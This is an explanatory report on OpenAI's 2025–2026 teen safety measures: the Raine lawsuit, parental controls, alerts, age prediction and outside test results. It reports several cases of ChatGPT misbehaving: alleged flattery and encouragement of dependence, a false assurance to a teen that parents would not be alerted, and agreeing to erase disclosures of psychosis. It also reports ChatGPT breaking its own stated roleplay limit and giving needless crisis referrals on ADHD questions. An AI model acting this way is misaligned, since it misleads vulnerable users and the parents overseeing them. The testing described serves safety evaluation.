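# OpenAI's youth safety programme of 2025: parental controls, age prediction and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

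## The Raine lawsuit and what OpenAI promised

In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, began announcing measures to protect users under 18. They include parental controls, a model that estimates whether a user is a minor (age prediction) and an outside advisory group, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI says it had started some of this work earlier in the year, but it made most of its public promises in the three weeks after a California couple sued the company over the death of their son.

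Adam Raine, a high school student, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his ChatGPT conversations when they searched his devices afterwards. On August 26, 2025, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### What the parents allege

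In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the Raines bring seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. The fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are wrongful death, for the family's own loss, and a survival action, which carries forward the claims Adam could have brought himself. The parents want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for minors.

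Adam Raine's parents allege three design faults in GPT-4o, the model he used. First, OpenAI's written rules required the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Second, the company had built no automatic stop for conversations about suicide, although its systems already refused requests for copyrighted text. Third, they say several features encouraged dependence: memory that was on by default, human-sounding expressions of empathy, flattery, and replies that encouraged users to send another message.

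The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI dropped its practice of outright refusal and told the model to stay in the conversation and let users "feel heard and understood". The family also alleges that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025. OpenAI gives a different chronology, dating the training of its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language to early 2023, more than a year before the alleged May 2024 change.

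The most specific allegations concern what OpenAI's systems detected. Its moderation software estimates the probability that each message contains self-harm content. The Raines say it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's memory had stored his age, in which case OpenAI could have identified him as a minor without age prediction. Yet no safeguard ended the conversations, alerted his parents or required human help.

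These figures need some care because the family's lawyers filed them at the very start of the case and did not explain alongside them how they obtained the scores. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which they regard as the plainest warning of all, also complicates their argument because it scored 0% for self-harm risk. Even on the family's account, the software sometimes missed the danger and sometimes detected it with no result. The spread of scores also matters for any later alert system, which would have had 23 messages to act on if it reacted only above 90% confidence and 181 if it was set at 50%.

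### OpenAI's first reply and its defence in court

In its first statement, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI offered sympathy to the family and said it was reviewing the filing. On the day of the lawsuit, the company published a longer post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam.

OpenAI admitted in that post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers, the programs used to determine what to block, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

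The Raines' lawyers point to the technical report that OpenAI published with its next model, GPT-5, on August 7, 2025. In the category covering self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5% over several rounds of conversation. This is better evidence than most of the complaint because it comes from OpenAI's own testing, though it describes the model in general and doesn't show what happened in one teenager's chats. The problem persisted after OpenAI's first round of promises, and in May 2026 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further work on risk that builds up over time.

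In its formal answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI counted more than 100 replies in which ChatGPT referred him to a crisis hotline or other human help. Its lawyers also wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his attempts to get help, Carrier Management (2025) reported.

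OpenAI also cited its terms of use in its defence. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it blamed any harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because the terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that the company relied on its restrictions on use by under-18s and on a clause limiting its liability. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of ignoring the facts the family had put forward about GPT-4o.

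The two sides partly agree about the referrals. The Raines themselves describe ChatGPT suggesting outside help and then continuing the conversation. They dispute whether a referral is enough if the harmful conversation continues. Their case also does not require ChatGPT to have been the only cause of the death. They allege that its defects were "a substantial factor", so the earlier risk factors that OpenAI describes could also have contributed.

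Outsiders could do little to check either reading at the time because OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selectively. In a December update, it reported that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and said it would follow the court's decision.

### Where the litigation stands

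Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits in November 2025, over suicides and harmful delusions. The plaintiffs in those suits asked for a single judge to manage them together with Raine, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which covered twelve cases. He also paused all of them, including Raine, the oldest, until a coordinating judge took over.

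By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the strict liability claims fail and the families have to rely on negligence and their other claims.

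One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT's safeguards were still insufficient.

These remain allegations, and no judge or jury has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The February 2026 order set no trial date, and it is unclear from coverage up to December 1, 2026 whether the court has since set one for the Raine case.

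State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents.

### Official pressure in September 2025

Public officials acted within days of the Raine complaint. On September 5, 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about the deaths and asked what it was doing to protect young users. They had unusual leverage because both were reviewing the company's plan to restructure. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders began a study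 and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, the day OpenAI published its plans for age prediction.

### The promises, in order

OpenAI made its commitments in three steps. The August 26 post set out four areas of work. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company previewed its plans for the next 120 days, through December 31, 2025. On September 16 it published *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and an essay by Altman, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025).

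| Date (2025) | What OpenAI said it would do | Timing it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Focus area 1: respond to more kinds of mental crisis, beyond acute self-harm | None |
| August 26 | Focus area 2: one-click access to emergency services; explore a network of licensed therapists | None |
| August 26 | Focus area 3: explore ways for users to reach trusted contacts, or to have ChatGPT alert one | None |
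| August 26 | Focus area 4: stronger protections for teens, including parental controls | "Soon" for the controls |
| September 2 | Let parents link to a teen's account, manage features such as memory, and receive alerts about acute distress; apply age-appropriate rules by default | Within a month |
| September 2 | Send some sensitive conversations to a slower "reasoning" model, which follows safety rules more consistently in OpenAI's tests | "Soon" |
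| September 2 | Say more about the Expert Council and a network of physicians | Within the 120 days |
| September 16 | Add hours when a teen cannot use ChatGPT | End of September |
| September 16 | Estimate who is under 18, treat doubtful cases as minors, and let adults prove their age | None |
| September 16 | Refuse flirtatious talk with teens, and discussion of suicide even in fiction | None |
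| September 16 | Try to reach the parents of a teen with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if that fails and harm is imminent | None |

Only the parental controls had a firm deadline. For the rest of the 120-day plan, OpenAI promised to launch "as many of these improvements as possible" within the year, a commitment so loosely worded that it would be hard to break. OpenAI said it was only "exploring" several of the August items, and it gave no date for age prediction, the most ambitious measure.

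In August, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, by mid-September, it was prepared to do so for teenagers. The Raines also wanted ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user kept returning to self-harm. OpenAI did not promise this in any of these posts, though it did promise to alert parents and to make ChatGPT refuse certain subjects.

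### Altman's argument for putting safety first

Altman's essay explains the reasoning behind the September 16 measures. His first principle is privacy. People tell AI systems things they might otherwise tell a doctor or lawyer, so he thinks these conversations deserve similar legal protection, with exceptions for the gravest risks. His second principle is freedom, which he says OpenAI describes internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, he thinks ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

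The third principle, protecting teenagers, conflicts with the other two. Under it, a teenager who asks for help with the same story should not get it, and one who confides suicidal thoughts cannot count on secrecy. To treat teenagers and adults differently, OpenAI has to work out which users are teenagers, and in some cases or countries it may ask for an identity document. Altman calls this a privacy compromise for adults but a worthwhile one.

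He defends the ordering only by saying that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection. The Raine case suggests further reasons. A parent and child can usually recover from an unwelcome alert, but a death is permanent. A teenager in crisis may also be the person least able to judge whether secrecy is harmful. And if the family's account is correct, OpenAI's software held months of warnings that nobody who could have helped saw.

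The objection is that some teenagers need privacy from a parent. The parent may be violent or the cause of the distress, or an alert may reveal something the child had good reason to hide, such as being gay in a hostile home. Even in loving families, a teenager who knows that ChatGPT may report a conversation might stop confiding in it, or use it without an account and lose the safeguards tied to that account. Doctors have long faced the same problem, and many keep a young patient's confidences unless there is a risk of serious harm.

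That compromise fits OpenAI's product announcement better than it fits Altman's version. The announcement's trigger for telling a parent is "acute distress", which is close to the doctors' exception. Altman's trigger is suicidal ideation, meaning any thoughts of suicide, which are far more common among teenagers than attempts. He requires imminent harm only for contacting the authorities. Read literally, his version would send alerts to many more families, including more of those in which telling a parent makes things worse. It also commits OpenAI to trying to reach the parents of any such teenager, whereas the announcement describes alerts only as part of parental controls, which require families to link their accounts.

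## Parental controls and the response to a teen in distress

OpenAI launched parental controls, including quiet hours, on September 29, 2025, within the one-month deadline it had set. The controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, and the teenager can refuse.

### Linking accounts

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a procedure in which a parent invites the teen, who accepts, or the teen invites the parent. Requiring both to agree stops a parent from imposing the controls in secret, but it also lets the teenagers who are most at odds with their parents refuse them. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late November 2026, adds that a teen can link to only one parent at a time. If separated parents share custody, only one of them can receive parental alerts.

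Linking a parent's account to a teen's turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. Only the parent can turn the filter off. The parent can also change the other settings below, some of which OpenAI added in 2026.

| Setting | Default, late 2026 | What a parent gains by changing it | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
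| Reduce sensitive content | On | Fuller answers for an older teen | This filter, though other teen protections stay |
| Saved memories | On where available | Less personal replies, which may weaken attachment | Continuity in schoolwork, and perhaps some detection of distress |
| Use of chats to improve models | On | Keeps the teen's conversations out of training | Nothing for the teen |
| Voice mode | On | Removes spoken conversation | Hands-free use and speaking practice |
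| Image generation | On | Prevents violent, sexual or doctored pictures | Pictures for school or hobbies |
| Quiet hours | Off | Blocks ChatGPT at set times, such as at night | Homework help, and any crisis referral, at those times |
| Study mode and Study hours | Off | New chats start with tutoring | Little, because the teen can leave the mode |
| Health | On where available | Disconnects and deletes synced health data | Answers based on that data |
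| Network access for code; cloud browser | On | Limits how ChatGPT Work, a mode that runs code and browses, reaches the internet | Some coding and research projects |

The hardest choice is whether to leave ChatGPT's memory on. The Raines allege that memory encouraged their son's dependence on ChatGPT. But the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the controls, suggests leaving it on, according to Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*. The group argues that memory makes ChatGPT a better tutor and may help it detect distress that builds over several conversations.

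Parents cannot read their teen's conversations, live or afterwards, and OpenAI's support staff will not give them a transcript even after an alert. This protects the teen's privacy, but a parent who gets an alert has to ask the teen what happened.

Either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teen does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, who then loses both the settings and the alerts. Consumer Reports points out that a teen can bypass the controls without triggering this notice by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in.

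### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch post, includes an update dated July 13, 2026. From then on, OpenAI would alert parents if it banned a linked teen's account for violent activity. It said it did not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. Parents could also make new chats default to Study Mode, in which ChatGPT guides a student with hints and questions.

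On August 18, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced parental alerts about eating disorders and Study Hours, which start new chats in Study Mode at chosen times. The alerts did not go live until September 10, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. By late November, OpenAI was also starting to tell parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over concern about violence to others.

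Teens without a linked parent get the safeguards of ChatGPT for Teens but no parental alerts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stated aim is to make the teen version safe even for families that never use the controls.

### From a worrying message to an alert

If a 15-year-old with a linked account writes that she wants to hurt herself, OpenAI's software first has to recognise the message as a sign of possible self-harm. OpenAI said this detection was working at launch, but it has not published what triggers it.

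ChatGPT can switch to a different model when it detects that a teen is in distress. By the end of September 2025, OpenAI was testing its promised switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). The switch was temporary and applied message by message.

OpenAI soon changed the plan. OpenAI (2025) said in October that routing was in use, but that users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would now get GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that help came more quickly. This gave up some of the reasoning models' consistency in following safety rules, unless OpenAI had improved the faster model enough to compensate. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement does not mention routing.

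A small, specially trained team reviews what the software flagged. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. The message describes the type of concern in general terms and may include advice or support resources. OpenAI presented both the review and the alert as working at launch.

OpenAI promised on September 16 to contact emergency services, but this was still a plan at launch, and the company said it was working out when and how to call them. On the help page of late November 2026, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and describes no procedure for doing so itself.

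OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alarm parents without cause, because it thinks parents can step in only if they hear of a possible danger. Human review should remove some false alarms, but it delays alerts and lets a stranger read part of what the teen wrote. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that, at launch, reviewers decided on each alert and parents could expect to wait hours. OpenAI has since set a target of one hour.

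### Early tests of the alerts

Three weeks after launch, Common Sense Media (2025) found that alerts about suicide or self-harm "frequently arrived over 24 hours later". It did not say in its announcement how many alerts it had timed. It credited OpenAI with "meaningful progress" but rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teens, partly because safeguards weakened in long conversations, a fault OpenAI had admitted in August.

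The Family Online Safety Institute, another nonprofit, ran behavioural tests with a simulated teen account in November 2025. The summary in Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* lists delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content among the gaps, but gives no timings.

AirDroid, which sells competing parental-control software, reported the fastest result. In June 2026 its testers wrote about self-harm and received alerts by email and in the parent's account within two minutes. A competitor has little reason to flatter OpenAI, so the result deserves some weight, though AirDroid does not say how many times it ran the test. Together these tests suggest that alerts can be quick, but they provide little evidence on the more important question of how often alerts fail to arrive.

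### The October 2026 assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. It ran about half of them between July 13 and August 17, 2026, and the rest between August 25 and September 28, after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Most of the accounts belonged to fictional users aged 13 to 17. On October 7, the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings, and urged OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT.

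OpenAI responded that it welcomed independent evaluation but did not believe the tests reflected how the safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*).

#### Missing alerts

For the alert experiment, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before the first conversation. They played four teenagers: one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

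Older accounts did only slightly better. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. The prompts triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, 251 of which warranted crisis resources. These also triggered two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject.

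OpenAI sent four alerts for 792 such prompts, but it may reasonably send one alert for a whole run of similar messages, so the ratio is not a miss rate. However, the alerts did not include the time of the conversation that triggered them, and OpenAI sent no more even though the testers continued.

The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI says this is because accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The company told the Associated Press, in a statement carried in KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, that "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active.

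Either explanation could account for why old accounts produced alerts and new ones did not. But the Institute says some new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, so OpenAI's explanation probably does not cover every case. The Institute does not say how many such accounts there were. Its own explanation is also weak in one respect, because it says the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of crisis conversations behind them, yet it dates one suicide alert to August 28, three days after its second round of testing began.

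The delay matters even if OpenAI is right, because a parent may link accounts just when a child seems to be in trouble. According to the Institute, OpenAI added a mention of the delay to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the assessment. Testers also found that ChatGPT assured a teen on one linked account that it would not contact parents, although alerts were on. The Institute says some mental health apps for teens phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

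#### Missed crisis referrals

The Institute's psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
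| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals is based on its 74% referral rate, which does not count advice to tell a parent. That advice became more common. The fall from 77% amounts to only about six prompts and could be due to chance. The share of replies that gave a hotline fell further, but the change varied widely by topic. It dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The model itself may have changed between July and September, as the Institute acknowledges, so the teen settings may not be the cause.

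OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline displays to users under 18 over the period. OpenAI and the testers could both be right, because a count of displays rises if more teens use ChatGPT or if it offers hotlines to people who don't need them. In the tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that did not warrant one. The more important figure is the share of teens needing a referral who got one, which OpenAI has not published.

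The replies also became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on the teen's immediate safety, but afterwards 13% did. In one conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking, and ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory.

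The Institute sets a stricter test for five severe harms it calls Red Lines, requiring a referral to help on at least 95% of the prompts that warrant one. ChatGPT made too few referrals to pass on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. Under the Institute's rules, one such failure is enough to make the safety rating "Unacceptable", however well the product does elsewhere. ChatGPT did generally refuse to provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound.

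#### Friend-like talk, Study Hours and what held

Under OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a teen. The Institute tested 168 prompts about relationships and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch, and found most of the answers functionally unchanged. In both rounds, ChatGPT replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when told that friends thought the teen talked to it too much. Some of the Institute's other examples are weaker, such as ChatGPT saying "I understand" or having a favourite colour, which few teenagers would take as proof of an inner life. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press reported a specific reply from OpenAI to this finding.

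OpenAI and the testers agree on the facts about Study Hours. Each message in the scheduled period starts with "@study", and a teen who deletes that prefix gets ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment the testers set. A teen can also get around Study Hours with a "Show me the answer" button. OpenAI says it made Study Hours flexible on purpose after consulting education experts and teens, and its help page says that Study Hours only set how new chats start. A parent who wants to block access has to use Quiet Hours, which worked in the tests unless the teen changed the device's time zone.

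ChatGPT also refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. When testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, it reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult.

### What would settle the dispute

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, the Associated Press noted. Its head of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, called the controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's 2025 launch post. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses the industry funding and asserts full editorial independence. If the funding had any influence, it probably softened the verdict.

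The Institute could answer the linking objection by publishing a log for each account showing when testers linked it, when the first explicit message came and how long they waited for an alert. Better still, it could repeat the experiment on accounts that have been linked for several days and used only for homework. It should also have different reviewers score the same replies and report how often they agree, which it did not calculate this time.

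OpenAI holds the more important evidence. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one. OpenAI could answer the last question by having outside clinicians label a sample of real conversations, with names removed, and reporting how many of the serious ones led to an alert. The same sample would give the true rate of crisis referrals. The under-18 evaluations that OpenAI now includes in its system cards, the technical reports on its models, cover how models handle sensitive content but not whether a parent is alerted in time.

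## Age prediction and the teen version of ChatGPT

Parental controls protect a teenager only if a parent sets them up and the teen agrees to link accounts. Torney and Radesky, drawing mainly on experience with social media, argue that such controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay partly blames companies that make the tools hard to find and use. Parents who don't know that their child confides in a chatbot also have no reason to open its settings.

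Age prediction does not require a parent's involvement, but it cannot help a teenager who uses ChatGPT without an account, and it has little data to use when a teenager opens a new account.

### From plan to rollout

OpenAI announced age prediction on September 16, 2025, as a long-term project and said parental controls would be families' most reliable tool in the meantime. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the start of the rollout on consumer plans on January 20, 2026. The European Union was to follow later, "in the coming weeks," because of regional requirements. It is unclear when that happened, but OpenAI had published rules for age verification in Italy by November 2026, so the system was presumably running in at least part of the EU.

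OpenAI also loosened its rule for users whose age is uncertain. In September 2025 it said it would default to "the under-18 experience" if it was not confident about someone's age. In January it promised only "a safer experience", which could mean less than the full teen version. Its current help page has no rule for such cases.

### How OpenAI decides which version a user gets

Users who say at sign-up that they are 13 to 17 go straight into the teen version. For other users, a model estimates whether the account holder is under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, the signals may include the general topics a person discusses, how and at what times of day they use ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. In January OpenAI also listed the user's stated age. OpenAI does not say how much each signal counts or what confidence level the model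 must reach before an account is moved to the teen version.

The estimate can change, so someone may lose the adult version after months of using it. For example, a 24-year-old retraining as a teacher might ask for help with algebra every evening. If the model classifies her as a teenager, OpenAI keeps her account active, applies the teen protections, and sends her an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify her age. She can ignore both and keep using the teen version. OpenAI mentions a separate notice that makes verification compulsory, sometimes with a deadline, but does not explain who receives it.

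Users who decide to verify their age do so through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. In Italy it may require both. If a user submits an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. Users may cover the document number before uploading the ID.

Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the verification. OpenAI says it receives and stores only the user's date of birth or estimated age, not the selfie or ID. The estimate presumably comes from the selfie, so a user who submits only a selfie replaces OpenAI's age prediction with another estimate, though probably a better one. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account.

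Anyone the model has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time. Other users have to check whether they can, because availability varies by account.

If ChatGPT wrongly moves a linked 16-year-old into the adult version, the parent cannot correct the mistake, because under the rules in OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the account holder can verify their age. The parent has to persuade the teen to prove that they are still a minor, which a teen who prefers the adult version has little reason to do. The family may then have to link the accounts again.

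### The trade-off between two errors

An age model can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and for a given model, reducing one error increases the other. The figures below are invented to show this effect and assume 100 million accounts, 10 million of them held by minors.

| Invented example | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors the model catches | 9 million (90%) | 9.7 million (97%) |
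| Minors it misses | 1 million | 0.3 million |
| Adults it wrongly flags | 4.5 million (5%) | 13.5 million (15%) |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 58% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults affects millions of people. The stricter setting protects 700,000 more minors but inconveniences 9 million more adults, about 13 for each additional minor protected.

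Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses some content until they verify their age with a selfie or an ID, while a 13-year-old wrongly placed in the adult version goes without the teen safeguards, possibly during a crisis. This favours a fairly strict setting, though less so if OpenAI makes the teen version much more restrictive or if many adults cannot or will not verify their age.

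### What is known about the real error rates

OpenAI has published neither rate, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out to Engadget in August 2026. The only figure made public comes from The Wall Street Journal's reporting on adult mode, the plan to allow sexual content for adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal found that OpenAI's system had "at one point" misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

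The reported rate is close to the 10% of minors missed under the looser setting in the example. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts weekly under-18 users at about 100 million. At the reported rate, 12 million of them would be treated as adults. The true number could be lower, because minors who give their real age get the teen version without age prediction.

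However, the error rate could be higher than 12% for minors who lie about their age, because stated age is one of the model's signals and a false birth date pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. Prediction matters most for these users, and an average over all minors would not show how often the model misses them.

Nobody has published the rate at which adults are wrongly flagged as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version during the rollout, so the error does happen. Without that rate, it is hard to judge the model's quality from the 12%, because OpenAI could lower that figure at any time by flagging more adults.

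### What an under-18 account gets

OpenAI applies its sensitive-content filter to accounts stated or estimated to belong to minors, whether or not a parent is involved. In December 2025 it also published its Under-18 Principles, separate rules for how the model should treat minors. OpenAI says these are consistent with its Teen Safety Blueprint, a broader policy document it had published earlier.

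OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets out four commitments:

- put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teens as teens, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- be transparent about what they can expect

Under the principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, body image and eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. For example, it should be cautious about helping a teenager hide an injury from a parent, even though an ordinary content filter might detect nothing graphic in the request.

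OpenAI tightened the principles when it launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language with teens and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, consciousness or a body. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it is not graphic. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT did not always follow this last rule. When asked to play a father caught in a shooting at a carnival, it said it would keep the violence non-graphic and then narrated the scene in the first person.

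ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and safeguards added to the ordinary chatbot, not a separate app or model. OpenAI began rolling it out worldwide on launch day and expected to finish in Australia by September 8, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). The differences below come from OpenAI's launch post, Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* and OpenAI's table for parents, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

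| | Adult account | Under-18 account |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | Ordinary answers, with Study Mode available | Reminders to use Study Mode when a teen seems to want a shortcut |
| Long sessions | Break reminders | More frequent break reminders, which also state that ChatGPT is an AI |
| Uploading images | No teen-specific warning | A warning before some private or sensitive images |
| Advertising | Possible on the Free and Go plans | None "currently" |
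| Explicit links in Atlas, OpenAI's browser | Some adults can turn the filter off | Filter on by default |

Some of these protections are weaker than they sound. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours moving between shorter chats saw none. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could therefore use ChatGPT all evening without a reminder.

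OpenAI kept its promise about advertising when the Institute checked free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, although ChatGPT often recommended products with prices and links to buy them. OpenAI makes this promise in its help articles and not in its legal terms, so it could easily drop the promise. Teens whom OpenAI mistakes for adults can still see adverts.

The Institute also found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or subject matter between the answers given to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of treating teens according to their stage of development. A frank answer about sex or alcohol may suit a 17-year-old about to leave home but be wrong for a 13-year-old. To treat them differently, however, OpenAI would have to estimate age more precisely, and it has not yet shown how well it can tell a minor from an adult.

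### OpenAI's own evaluations

With the August launch, OpenAI began including under-18 evaluations in its system cards. These test how well a model meets teen-specific standards in difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. OpenAI gave no scores in the launch announcement.

These evaluations are useful for comparing successive models. If a new model answers more questions about buying alcohol under age, for example, OpenAI should be able to see the change before a teenager encounters it. But OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases, so a score of 90% would not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

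They also measure only the model's answers, not the rest of the product. A model could follow the teen rules perfectly in testing and still give adult answers to a 14-year-old whose account OpenAI has classified as an adult's. To judge ChatGPT for Teens as a whole, outsiders would need results for each of its parts, including age prediction. The Youth AI Safety Institute says OpenAI has published no such data, but credits it with disclosing more about this launch than many companies do.

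### Privacy and misclassified adults

*Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*, published by Tech Policy Press two weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, warned that the behavioural signals used to infer age come close to surveillance, but that collecting less data could make the estimates less accurate and miss younger teens. Google was already testing a similar method based on search history, YouTube viewing and account age.

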